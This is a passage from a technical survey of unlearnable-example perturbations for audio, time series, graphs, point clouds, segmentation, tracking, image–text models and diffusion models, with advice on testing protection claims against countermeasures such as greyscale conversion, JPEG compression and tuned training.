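A fixed limit on loudness would be a poor guide to what listeners notice. The same faint hiss can be obvious during a pause and inaudible under a drum. Loud sounds hide quieter ones that are close to them in time and pitch, an effect known as auditory masking. A hearing-based bound therefore sets a separate limit for each moment t and frequency f:

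$$P_\delta(t,f)\le M(t,f),$$

where P is the power of the noise and M is the masking threshold, the most power that the original recording would hide. The owner can add more noise to a dense passage and must add almost none to silence.

The 2025 survey by Li and colleagues covers error-minimizing noise for music and speech. HarmonyCloak, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, is designed for music. Another method protects recordings from speaker verification systems, which check whether a voice belongs to a particular person.

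Compression may remove such noise. Formats such as MP3 save space by discarding sound that listeners are unlikely to hear, which can include noise kept below a masking threshold. An owner should therefore compress the protected recording before testing it, as with a photograph meant for a social network.

### Time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a heart trace or a household's power use. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples For Time Series*, add noise that changes each value by at most 5% of the largest magnitude in its series. If a heart trace peaks at 1 millivolt, every value can move by up to 0.05 millivolts. A change of that size could be hard to see at the peak but easy on the flat stretches between beats. The paper reports no test with human viewers.

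The owner can also protect only part of a series, such as one person's words in a recorded conversation. A control vector v is 1 at the protected times and 0 elsewhere. The noise then minimizes

$$\big|\mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta\odot v;\theta),y)-\mathcal{L}(F(x\odot(1-v);\theta),y)\big|.$$

The first loss is for the series with noise in the protected segments, and the second is for the series with those segments set to zero. If the two losses are made equal, the network should learn no more than if the owner had cut those segments out.

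Jiang and colleagues call this error-minimizing noise, but the formula doesn't always lower the error. When the protected segments cover the whole series, the second loss is calculated on a series of zeros and is usually high, so the noise would have to keep the loss high too.

They trained a recurrent network, which reads a series one step at a time, on ten datasets. The table shows its percentage accuracy on clean test data for three of the datasets, grouped by how much of each series carried noise.

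| Dataset | No noise | 20% of each series | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BirdChicken | 96.0 | 19.3 | 12.1 | 8.8 |
| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 94.6 | 16.9 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Arabic Digits (speech) | 99.4 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the drop came from the first 20%. However, BirdChicken has only two classes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and swapping the predicted labels would turn the reported 8.8% into 91.2%. Noise that hid the information should have left accuracy near 50%, so this result needs an independent check.

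These percentages describe how much of each series carried noise, not how many series did. Jiang and colleagues tested a partly protected dataset only for generative models, which learn to produce artificial series. They perturbed half of the series in one class, trained a generative model on that class, and used its output to train a classifier. The classifier's average accuracy on real data fell below 10%. They did not train a generative model on the clean half alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the perturbed half did.

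### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as people and their friendships. An edge either exists or doesn't, so the owner faces the same problem as with words. *GraphCloak* (2023) gives this as the reason methods designed for images don't carry over to graphs.

*Unlearnable Graph* (2023) proposes error-minimizing changes to a graph's structure. A gradient can guide the choice of edges much as it guides the choice of words. Write A for a table that contains 1 where two nodes are connected and 0 where they are not, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to an entry. Adding or removing the edge between nodes i and j changes the loss by approximately

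$$(1-2A_{ij})\,g_{ij}.$$

For example, if the gradient is −0.3 for two unconnected people, adding a friendship between them lowers the loss by about 0.3. If the gradient is 0.2 for two friends, removing their friendship lowers the loss by about 0.2. A budget limits the number of changes, so a 5% budget on a graph with 1,000 edges would allow 50.

*Unlearnable Graph* describes its perturbed graphs as indistinguishable from the originals "under visual inspections". This is a weak standard because nobody checks a large network by eye. In a social network, two people may also easily notice a false friendship between them, even if it can't be seen in a drawing of the graph.

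*MUGEN* (2026) keeps all the edges and labels, so the natural thing to perturb is the information attached to the nodes. The method is meant to protect the data whether the trainer classifies single nodes, classifies whole graphs or predicts missing edges, because the owner may not know which task the trainer will choose. In edge prediction, the edges are the labels, so changing them would make the released data false.

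### 3D point clouds

A point cloud describes an object as a list of points on its surface, each with three coordinates. Separate noise for each point would roughen the surface, and a trainer could smooth it again. *Unlearnable 3D Point Clouds* (2024) instead applies one transformation to all the objects in a class. The most effective combination was rotation and scaling:

$$x'=\lambda_y R_y x,$$

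where R is the rotation for class y and λ its scaling factor. Every chair might turn by one angle and every table by another. The distances between an object's points all change by the same factor, so its shape stays exactly the same. No bound on the movement of single points is needed, and a chair turned to one side still looks like a chair.

The owner chooses the transformations without a surrogate, so this noise neither minimizes nor maximizes a network's error. The paper explains the transformations' effect with a simplified model in which each class consists of random values around an average. In an invented two-dimensional example, two classes have averages (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best classifier for this data is right 97.7% of the time.

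Rotating the first class by 120 degrees and the second by 90 moves their averages to (−1, 1.73) and (0, −2). These are still far apart, so the best classifier for the rotated data gets 97.3% of it right. But its dividing line runs almost horizontally, with both original averages on the wrong side, so it classifies only 30% of the unrotated data correctly.

The trainer may be able to undo the transformation, as with other class-wise noise. Randomly rotating every training object would hide the link between angle and class, and resizing all objects to a standard size would remove the scaling. A trainer with a few clean objects from each class could also estimate the rotation and reverse it.

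## Segmentation, tracking, image–text models and image generators

A classifier predicts one label for each image, and it can learn to do so from a noise pattern shared by the images in a class. Segmentation models outline every object, trackers follow one object through a video, image–text models match images with sentences, and image generators produce new images. To protect data from these models, the owner has to link the noise to something other than a class label.

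### Segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as road, car or person. A common score is mIoU (mean intersection over union). For each class, it divides the number of pixels the network labels correctly by the number that either the network or the true labels assign to that class, then averages over the classes. Ye and colleagues had found that noise made for classification barely hindered segmentation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *UnSeg*, found that class-wise random noise also had little effect, lowering mIoU by only 10 to 20 points on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. Colored patches worked better, reducing mIoU from over 70% after clean training to 11% for one network and 19% for another.

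UnSeg trains a single noise generator that an owner can use on any picture. It builds on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which learned from 11 million images to outline whatever object a user indicates. UnSeg freezes SAM's weights and adds a small trainable part that turns SAM's features into noise:

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\tanh\!\big(F\,T^{\top}\big).$$

F holds the features at each pixel, and T holds three learned lists of weights, which give three noise values per pixel. Tanh outputs values between −1 and 1, so the noise stays within the bound ε without clipping.

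Training uses the min-min objective of error-minimizing noise. A surrogate with SAM's architecture learns for one epoch to outline objects in perturbed images, and the generator then trains for three epochs to make that task easier. Training on 44,320 images took about ten hours on eight GPUs. Afterwards, the owner marks an object and the generator produces its noise in a single pass, changing pixel values by up to 8/255 on the object and 2/255 elsewhere.

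The first version of this procedure produced weak noise because the generator lowered the loss so quickly that the surrogate hardly learned anything. Sun and colleagues solved this by training with a smaller ε, then using the full value to protect images. On Pascal VOC, this reduced the trained model's mIoU from about 20% to about 7%.

The table shows results for Mask2Former, a segmentation network, trained on three other datasets. AP (average precision) measures how well a network finds and outlines individual objects. CUDA is an earlier method that applies a different filter to the images of each class. All scores are percentages on clean test images.

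| Dataset | Measure | Clean data | Colored patches | CUDA | UnSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | AP | 43.7 | 10.8 | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| ADE20K (varied scenes) | mIoU | 47.2 | 25.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 |
| Cityscapes (streets) | AP | 37.4 | 20.5 | 29.9 | 2.3 |
| Cityscapes (streets) | mIoU | 79.4 | 25.5 | 65.8 | 10.9 |

The same noise also lowered the AP of an object detector, which draws boxes instead of outlines, from 48.7% to 6.1% on COCO. One generator can therefore serve many datasets and several tasks. Autoregressive noise had little effect, leaving 68.9% mIoU on Cityscapes, but the comparison may be unfair because Sun and colleagues kept its ℓ2 norm at 1, the value for tiny CIFAR-10 images. If that limit applied to a whole 512 by 512 pixel image, a typical pixel value would change by only 0.3 levels, compared with 4.6 on CIFAR-10.

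UnSeg is much weaker when an owner protects only some kinds of object. With five Pascal VOC classes protected, their average score fell from 68% to 33%, and birds still scored 58.6%. The outlines in the tests came from each dataset's own annotations, so the noise ended exactly where the trainer's labels did. UnSeg might work less well if the owner drew a rough outline, or added noise to a face when the trainer labels the whole person.

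JPEG compression raised mIoU on Pascal VOC from 5.8% to 44.8%, more than halfway back to the clean score of 75.1%. Mixing in clean images raised it further. When 80% of the images carried noise, training on the mix gave 72.4%, compared with 71.5% from the clean images alone and 76.2% with every image clean. The protected images added little (a leakage of 19%), but the trainer still got a good model.

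### Object tracking in video

A tracker receives a box around an object in the first frame of a video and has to find that object in later frames. SiamFC, a simple tracker, computes features for the object and for a later frame, then slides the object's features over the frame's to find the best match. It learns from pairs of frames and relies on the object looking similar in both, whatever its class.

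*Temporal Unlearnable Examples* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to videos so that a tracker learns to match the noise rather than the object. The first version of the method optimizes one error-minimizing perturbation per video, resizes it to fit the object's box in each frame and adds it there. A network can then find the object by looking for the same noise in the next frame, without learning how an object's appearance changes as it moves.

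The full method replaces these fixed perturbations with a generator that takes the object and its box and produces noise for that frame in one pass. The generator trains together with a SiamFC surrogate to lower the tracking loss. A second loss makes the surrogate's features for two perturbed views of an object similar to each other but different from those of clean views, including clean views of the same object. This encourages the surrogate to match by noise rather than appearance.

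When Wu and colleagues trained OSTrack, a more advanced tracker, on the perturbed videos, adding the second loss lowered the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes from 41.6% to 18.0%. The percentages in the table compare the full method with older ones on clean test videos from GOT-10k.

| Tracker | Clean training | Error-minimizing noise | Adversarial poison | Temporal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
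| SiamFC | 35.5 | 21.4 | 32.9 | 12.1 |
| OSTrack | 71.0 | 26.3 | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| SeqTrack | 74.7 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| HIPTrack | 77.4 | 63.0 | – | 43.2 |

The noise transferred well from SiamFC to newer trackers, although adversarial poisons did slightly better against OSTrack on this measure. HIPTrack kept over half of its score because it builds on another tracker whose weights stay frozen. Pretrained weights similarly reduce the noise's effect on classifiers.

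Wu and colleagues also examined which parts of a frame the tracker DropTrack attended to. After training on perturbed videos, it relied heavily on the noise and attended to the wrong places in clean videos. This finding supports their explanation more directly than the drop in overlap does.

The generator took seven hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with 33 hours for the per-video perturbations, and it also works on new videos. Wu and colleagues used it to perturb a second dataset, LaSOT, without retraining the generator. A tracker trained on the perturbed videos had an overlap of 4.1%, down from 55.6%. The method was less effective against video segmentation, which follows an object's outline instead of its box. XMem, a segmentation network, fell from 84.5% to 64.2% on one benchmark, so it was still useful. All these comparisons used training sets in which every video was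 perturbed, so they don't show how well the method works when a trainer also has clean videos.

### Pictures with captions

CLIP and similar models also use contrastive learning, but each matching pair is a picture and its caption, so there are no class labels to link the noise to. Thousands of cat photographs may have thousands of different captions, and a single "cat" pattern cannot identify which caption belongs to which photograph. Class-wise patterns and class-targeted poisons therefore have no direct equivalent for these models.

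Error-minimizing noise can still lower the loss for each pair. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, argue that the resulting link is hard to learn because the captions' features are so spread out. Their method, MEM, changes both halves of the pair. It adds noise to the picture and three or five words to the start of the caption:

$$\min_{\delta,\,t}\ \mathbb{E}_{(I,T)}\Big[\min_{f}\mathcal{L}\big(f(I+\delta,\;t\oplus T)\big)\Big].$$

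I is the picture, T its caption, t the added words and f the surrogate; ⊕ puts the added words in front of the caption. Projected gradient descent updates the noise, and a gradient-guided search replaces the added words, much like the search for replacement words in text. While updating the noise, the method shuffles the original captions among the pictures but keeps each picture's added words with it. The noise can then lower the loss only by matching those words.

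The words can look odd. One caption became "Conde matsu grinding a man and two dogs in the snow". When Liu and colleagues limited the search to words that fit the sentence, the same caption began "There he saw", but protection was weaker.

The usual test for such models is retrieval. Given a picture, the model ranks all the test captions, and the score is the share of correct captions that rank in the top ten. In the reverse test, the model ranks pictures for a given caption. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *T2UE*, repeated these tests for their own method, described below. The table gives both teams' scores on Flickr30k, in percent, for models trained from random weights.

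| Training data | Liu and colleagues, picture to caption | Liu and colleagues, caption to picture | Ma and colleagues, picture to caption | Ma and colleagues, caption to picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.5 | 42.7 | 49.3 | 44.1 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 9.6 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Adversarial poison | 36.7 | 35.6 | 39.7 | 37.2 |
| MEM, three added words | 3.8 | 2.2 | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| T2UE | – | – | 18.2 | 15.6 |
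| Random guessing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The two teams agree on everything except MEM, which almost prevented learning in one study and had almost no effect in the other. This may be because the second study did not keep the added words, which MEM's noise is designed to match. Ma and colleagues argue that MEM fails if the trainer removes or rephrases those words.

On the larger MS-COCO dataset, ordinary error-minimizing noise lowered the picture-to-caption score from 65.1% to 1.7%. MEM with three added words lowered it by the same amount, but pushed the correct caption further down the ranking, to a median position of 1,705, compared with 1,213 for ordinary noise. Liu and colleagues think ordinary noise works better on larger datasets because more of the captions resemble one another.

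Liu and colleagues also tried MEM on a task closer to ordinary use, fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model on photographs of 200 celebrities with invented names. The ResNet-50 version put the right name in its top ten 80.7% of the time after training on clean pairs, but only 6.7% after training on protected pairs. The vision transformer version still reached 93.3% with protected pairs, compared with 94% with clean ones. MEM therefore gave the transformer practically no protection, though Liu and colleagues describe the protection as "reduced". The noise did work on the transformer when it was trained from random weights, so the failure probably depends on pretraining as well as architecture.

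### Noise from a caption alone

Generating the noise can take more computing power than a phone has, but sending a private picture to an outside service would expose it. T2UE lets the owner send only a description of the picture. A generator adapted from a text-to-image network turns the description and some random numbers into noise, which the owner adds to the picture on their own device.

The generator trains on public pairs of pictures and captions. It learns to add noise that helps a frozen CLIP model match each picture with the right caption, so the noise comes to encode the caption's meaning. Unlike the surrogate used for ordinary error-minimizing noise, the CLIP model never trains on the perturbed pictures.

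On Flickr30k, T2UE lowered the picture-to-caption score to 18.2%, a large drop but still three times the score with ordinary error-minimizing noise. It was also weaker than that noise in most of Ma and colleagues' other retrieval tests. In image classification, where the noise came from descriptions of the classes, a ResNet-18 reached only 10.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all images in a class shared the same noise. A class name is evidently easier to encode than a detailed caption. T2UE keeps the picture itself private but still reveals its content to the service, and it protects captioned pictures less than ordinary error-minimizing noise does.

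Later work covers large vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. Unlearnable noise made for CLIP does not automatically work on these models. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) addresses their unauthorized fine-tuning.

### How a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. To train it, a program mixes a training picture x with Gaussian noise n, which it draws afresh each time:

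$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,n,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\|\hat n-n\|^2.$$

Here n̂ is the network's prediction of the noise. The number aₜ is close to 1 at early steps, when the picture is still clear, and close to 0 at late steps, when little of it remains. The loss compares the predicted noise with the real noise, so no labels are needed.

Predicting the noise amounts to reconstructing the picture, because anyone who knows the mixture and one ingredient can calculate the other. If x̂ is the picture that the network's prediction implies, then

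$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{a_t}{1-a_t}\,\|\hat x-x\|^2.$$

In an invented example, the pixel value is 0.5, the noise value is 1.2 and aₜ = 0.64. The mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.12. A network that estimates the pixel as 0.8 predicts noise of (1.12 − 0.64)/0.6 = 0.8. Its loss is 0.16, and the second formula gives the same value.

The owner can therefore perturb a picture to raise the loss, which moves it towards images the surrogate reconstructs badly, or to lower the loss, which moves it towards images the surrogate already reconstructs well.

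### Raising the loss

Most protections against image generators raise the loss. They are often a response to DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a pretrained generator on a few pictures of one person or object. The user pairs those pictures with a prompt such as "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is a rare string that comes to stand for the person. The user can then ask for new pictures of "sks person" in any situation.

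*Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) perturbs a person's photographs so that a model fine-tuned on them produces poor pictures of that person. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), the method has two versions. One raises the loss of a surrogate model already fine-tuned on clean photographs, and the other alternates between updating the surrogate and updating the perturbation. *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes alternating methods as more effective against fine-tuning.

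*Unlearnable Examples for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) also alternates between training a surrogate model and updating the perturbation. The surrogate is trained to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and the perturbation is then updated to raise it. Despite the paper's title, this is the opposite of error-minimizing noise.

The perturbation fades as Gaussian noise replaces the picture. Under the paper's noise schedule, it keeps only about 28% of its size halfway through the 1,000 steps. An improved version of the method, EUDP, therefore computes the perturbation mostly at steps where it is still strong and where the process adds a lot of Gaussian noise.

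For the main test, Zhao and colleagues trained diffusion models from random weights on CIFAR-10. They scored the results with FID, which measures how far the statistics of the generated pictures are from those of real ones, so a higher value means worse pictures. AdvDM is an earlier method that does not train its surrogate on the perturbed pictures.

| Perturbation | FID at 16/255 | FID at 32/255 |
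|---|---|---|
| None | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Random noise | 31.50 | 65.13 |
| AdvDM | 34.01 | 79.91 |
| EUDP | 60.75 | 112.67 |

At a perturbation bound of 16/255, twice the usual bound for classifiers, random noise accounts for about half of EUDP's effect. Random noise does little harm to a classifier, but a generator learns to reproduce the noise in its training pictures along with their content. FID can therefore be high because the generated pictures are grainy, even if the model has learned what cats or ships look like.

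Protecting two of the ten classes raised FID from 8.55 to 58.17 for those classes and from 4.27 to 7.81 for the other eight. Zhao and colleagues describe the quality of the eight clean classes as similar to that after clean training, although their FID nearly doubled. When they protected randomly chosen pictures instead, the damage grew with the protected share and was already clear at 50%. A classifier usually regains its accuracy at that share, but a generator that learns to reproduce a mixed dataset would probably produce both clean and perturbed-looking pictures.

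They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on protected artworks and pictures of objects, but judged the results only by eye. Fine-tuning with DreamBooth produced low-quality pictures that did not match the prompt and repeated the training pictures. That might be enough for an artist who wants to prevent imitations, but a person worried about fake portraits might still be recognizable in the output.

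### Lowering the loss

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MYOPIA*, use error-minimizing noise against DreamBooth. The aim is for the model to fit the noise quickly and then stop learning, before it picks up the person's face. The gradient of the diffusion loss, given in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026), supports part of this reasoning:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=2J^{\top}(\hat n-n).$$

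J describes how the prediction changes with the weights θ. If the prediction error n̂ − n is close to zero, the gradient is usually small, so the weights barely change.

For classifiers, the "nothing to learn" explanation does not hold at the start of training, because the trainer's random weights differ from the surrogate's. It is more plausible for image generators, since the person protecting the photographs and the person training on them may start from the same downloaded model. But a protected photograph has to produce a low loss at many noise levels, and the model can still learn something about the face from any remaining error.

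MYOPIA alternates for ten rounds between training a surrogate model on clean photographs and taking 100 gradient steps on the perturbation. It concentrates on late diffusion steps, which were the most useful for reconstructing facial details in its experiments. EUDP favors much earlier steps, around the 150th of 1,000, where less of the perturbation has faded. These choices don't contradict each other, because the two methods have different goals and models.

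MYOPIA hides its noise by estimating how much change people would notice at each pixel and adding more where texture or contrast conceals it. The perturbation limit is 0.5 before this adjustment, so it isn't comparable with the usual 8/255. MYOPIA also simulates blurring and JPEG compression while computing the noise.

Wu and colleagues tested MYOPIA on 50 people from each of two face datasets, protecting four photographs of each person and keeping four clean ones for reference. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DreamBooth for 1,000 steps and measured how closely the generated faces resembled the real ones. They report protection similar to Anti-DreamBooth's with less visible distortion.

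A third approach steers what the model learns. *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory* (2025) records how a model's weights change while it trains on chosen target pictures. It then perturbs the protected pictures so that training on them changes the weights in the same way. If this succeeds, the model learns the target instead of the owner's face or style.

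### Four photographs or five billion

When someone fine-tunes an image generator on one person's photographs, the owner of those photographs has an unusual advantage. DreamBooth may need only four photographs, and if all four come from an account whose pictures she has perturbed, the whole training set is protected. She can also guess which generator the trainer will start from, because a few public models are widely used.

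But a trainer who finds four clean photographs can ignore the protected ones, which removes this advantage. *Anti-DreamBooth* tested sets of four that mixed clean and protected photographs, and found that the method still worked with two clean photographs but became less effective with three. *Anti-DreamBooth* suggests that social networks could perturb every picture, with lawmakers' support, but this would not change pictures that people have already copied.

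Some newer tools imitate a person from a reference picture without fine-tuning, so there is no training for unlearnable examples to disrupt. *DLADiff* (2025) aims to protect against both these tools and fine-tuning. Protecting against these tools resembles protecting a stored photograph from face verification.

If a person's 500 portraits are scraped into a dataset of five billion captioned pictures, they make up one ten-millionth of it, so perturbing them could not noticeably worsen the model as a whole. At most, it might keep the model from learning that person's face or name. The closest experiment is Zhao and colleagues' test with two protected classes, but those classes made up a fifth of the dataset. The MEM and T2UE experiments protected entire datasets, the largest with tens of thousands of pictures, so their retrieval scores are weak evidence about one person's pictures in a web-scale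 collection.

A company that runs an image generator is in a better position because it can protect every picture it supplies. In *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) consider a rival who collects large numbers of these pictures to train a copy of the company's model. Their method, WaveGuard, perturbs the pictures before the company releases them. The rival can still add clean pictures from elsewhere.

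## Testing a claim that data are unlearnable

Accuracy figures for the same method vary widely between papers. For NTGA, a 2021 method, they range from 16% to 55% on fully perturbed CIFAR-10. A single low figure in a paper or on a tool's website is therefore weak evidence by itself. Anyone judging it needs to know when the researchers measured accuracy, how visible the noise was, how they trained the network, and whether they tried to remove the noise.

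### Record the best accuracy as well as the last

Many papers train a network for a fixed number of epochs and report only its final accuracy, which can hide a useful model from earlier in training. The ResNet-18 that ended at 8.15% on class-targeted poisons had reached 57.30% at epoch 8. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saw similar early peaks with autoregressive noise and class-wise random noise. Ye and colleagues found that when a model with a single linear layer was trained on perturbed data, its weights first approached the best solution and then drifted away from it.

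A tester should measure the model's accuracy on clean images after every epoch and report both the peak and the final value. The tester should choose the best epoch using one set of clean images and measure accuracy on another, because picking the highest of many readings on the same images slightly overstates accuracy.

A real trainer needs only a few clean images to find the peak accuracy. With 200 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 57% is about 3.5 percentage points, small enough for the trainer to notice a fall to 8%.

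### Compare methods at the same visibility

Papers often compare methods in one table even though the methods were allowed to perturb the data by different amounts. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared the features that networks learn from protected ImageNet images, they kept Huang and colleagues' bound of 16/255 for error-minimizing noise but used 8/255 for adversarial poisons.

Other methods use a different norm or no bound. The table gives the limits that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues list for CIFAR-10. The last two columns are calculated from those limits.

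| Noise | Stated limit | Largest possible ℓ2 norm | Limit on one pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise, adversarial poisons | ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 | 1.74 | 8 levels |
| Colored patches | ℓ2 norm of (6/255) × √3072 | 1.30 | no separate limit |
| Autoregressive noise | ℓ2 norm of 1 | 1.00 | no separate limit |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | none | 1.73 | 255 levels |

Turning one black pixel white is no larger a change in the ℓ2 norm than moving every value in the image by 8 levels, but it is 32 times as large in the ℓ∞ norm. Neither norm measures whether a person would notice the white pixel.

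*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs the images of each class with a different random filter instead of adding noise. For CIFAR-10, the filter covers 3 by 3 pixels, with one weight of 1 and eight random weights between 0 and 0.3. The eight random weights total 1.2 on average, so they supply more than half of each new pixel's value. A ResNet-18 trained on the blurred images reached 18.48% accuracy.

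As a control, Sadasivan and colleagues blurred every class with the same filter, and a network trained on those images reached 90.47% accuracy. So the blur itself removes little of the information needed for training, and most of the damage comes from using a different filter for each class. But the control doesn't show that people would overlook the blur, and the paper's tables compare CUDA with methods that change each pixel by at most 8/255.

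To compare methods fairly, a tester should run each at several strengths and plot accuracy against a measure of visible difference, such as LPIPS. People should also compare original and protected pictures of ordinary size, because no numerical measure fully predicts what people notice. Each method also needs a control that makes the same kind of change without linking it to the label, as in the single-filter test.

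### Tune the trainer's settings

Researchers who propose a method usually choose the training recipe used to test it. When Sadasivan and colleagues raised the radius of adversarial training from 4/255 to 8/255, accuracy with robust error-minimizing noise rose from 48.16% to 78.71%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got 8 points more at the same radius, so other settings, or differences in the noise, also affect accuracy.

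A larger radius can lower the trainer's accuracy. Against CUDA, accuracy was 44.40% at a radius of 4/255, 32.85% at 8/255 and 19.32% at 16/255. When Sadasivan and colleagues limited the trainer's perturbation by its ℓ2 norm instead, accuracy reached 51.19%. A tester therefore has to try a range of settings for each method.

Results for UEraser's high-loss augmentation differ even more. In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) ran it on six protected versions of CIFAR-10 using code from APBench, a public benchmark for testing protection methods and countermeasures under the same conditions. The table compares some of their results with those from Wang and colleagues' tests of DUNE. All figures are clean test accuracies in percent for a ResNet-18.

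| Noise | UEraser, Wang and colleagues | UEraser, Dang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 82.08 | 83.88 |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 66.46 | 88.39 |
| Autoregressive noise | 45.83 | 89.36 |
| Self-ensemble protection | 22.79 | 89.74 |

Self-ensemble protection looks strong in one study and almost useless in the other, where training on clean images with the same countermeasure gave 91.93% accuracy. The difference could come from the training schedule, the augmentations or the noise. Dang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and used the highest-loss versions only for the first 50. On error-minimizing noise, one combination of augmentations gave 69.24% accuracy and another gave 83.88%.

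A tester has to tune Dang and colleagues' countermeasure to each kind of noise. It trains a surrogate on protected images, then searches up to 18 augmentations for combinations that raise the surrogate's loss. Combinations found on error-minimizing noise gave 54.95% accuracy against NTGA, and a new search on NTGA's own images raised it to 85.88%. Against autoregressive noise, the combinations found on error-minimizing noise gave only 22.10%, compared with 89.36% for UEraser. Someone who had tried only those combinations would have called autoregressive noise robust.

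A claim that data are unlearnable should rest on the highest test accuracy that any tuned training method reached. The tests should include adversarial training at several radii and at least one pretrained network.

### Try greyscale and JPEG compression

Tests can easily overlook simple countermeasures while including computationally demanding ones. A ResNet-18 trained on images with robust error-minimizing noise reached about 27% accuracy in color, but 70.76% after Sadasivan and colleagues converted the images to greyscale.

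Greyscale conversion works against noise that differs between the color channels. A common formula adds 30% of the red value, 59% of the green and 11% of the blue. If the noise adds 8 levels to red and subtracts 4 from green, the grey value changes by only 0.30 × 8 − 0.59 × 4 = 0.04 levels. CUDA blurs all three channels, so the blur remains after conversion. Training on greyscale CUDA images gave only 20.12% accuracy.

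JPEG compression describes each small block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. If the rounding step is 20, a strength of 41 becomes 40. Noise that raises the strength to 47 has no effect, because 47 also becomes 40.

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) combines these two operations with a third, which reduces the number of brightness levels. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, point out that no single one of them works against every method. They also note that compression strong enough to remove the noise visibly damages the pictures. (This is a different group from the Yu and colleagues who studied linear separability.)

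Yu and colleagues replace JPEG with a variational autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Limiting the information in the code forces the network to leave something out, and it tends to leave out the noise. To explain this, they model one feature with two classes whose averages lie 2δ apart, each with spread σ. After scaling, the cost D of keeping the feature in the code satisfies

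$$\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2\ \le\ D\ \le\ \tfrac12\ln(1+r^2),\qquad r=\delta/\sigma.$$

Strong noise usually has class averages that are far apart and little spread within a class, which makes r large and the feature hard to keep. The property that makes noise easy for a classifier to learn therefore also makes it likely to be removed. The full method also estimates the noise and subtracts it. Yu and colleagues report that the method raised accuracy from 84%, the best earlier result, to 90% on CIFAR-10, and from 64% to 75% on an ImageNet subset. To use it, the trainer needs only the protected images and their labels.

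Testers should start by converting the training images to greyscale and, separately, compressing them with JPEG at several quality settings. For the greyscale test, they should also convert the clean test images, as Sadasivan and colleagues did. They should compare the results with those of a network trained on clean images after the same conversion, since the conversion itself can lower accuracy.

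### Check what the features contain

A network with low accuracy may still have learned something useful. If the noise causes errors only in the final layer, the features that layer receives may still describe the photograph well.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by retraining the final layer, a technique called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on protected images for 60 epochs and save its weights after each one.
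2. Freeze all the layers except the last, and compute features for 5,000 randomly chosen clean training images.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to those features and the correct labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on clean test images, and keep the best result over the saved epochs.

Steps 2 to 4 were repeated on networks with random weights to see how much the clean images contribute by themselves. The table gives the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

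| Training data for the features | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97 | 35.69 | 48.08 | 37.40 |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 69.99 | 64.73 | 71.70 | 68.97 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 66.79 | 72.08 | 62.19 | 55.58 |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73 | 36.98 | 40.12 | 60.53 |
| NTGA | 57.12 | 56.03 | 61.24 | 60.53 |
| Error-minimizing noise, sample-wise | 39.56 | 37.84 | 41.08 | 49.57 |
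| Error-minimizing noise, class-wise | 34.09 | 30.47 | 36.32 | 44.90 |

On a ResNet-18 with random weights, the clean images alone raised accuracy from the 10% expected by guessing to 35.97%. Features learned from adversarial poisons added another 34 points, although the network that learned them had originally done worse than guessing. These features kept improving throughout training. With autoregressive and random noise, the best features came from early epochs, before the network came to rely on the noise.

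Even for class-wise error-minimizing noise, the result depends on the network. With this noise, a ResNet-18 learned slightly worse features than random weights provide, but the transformer's features were 7.5 points better than random ones.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also report that, after reweighting, every ResNet-18 trained on protected images had a lower test loss than the one with random weights. They take this as further evidence that the networks learned useful features. The evidence is weak because the network with random weights had a loss of 2.379, worse than the 2.302 from giving all ten classes equal probability. Its linear classifier was evidently overconfident, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better features.

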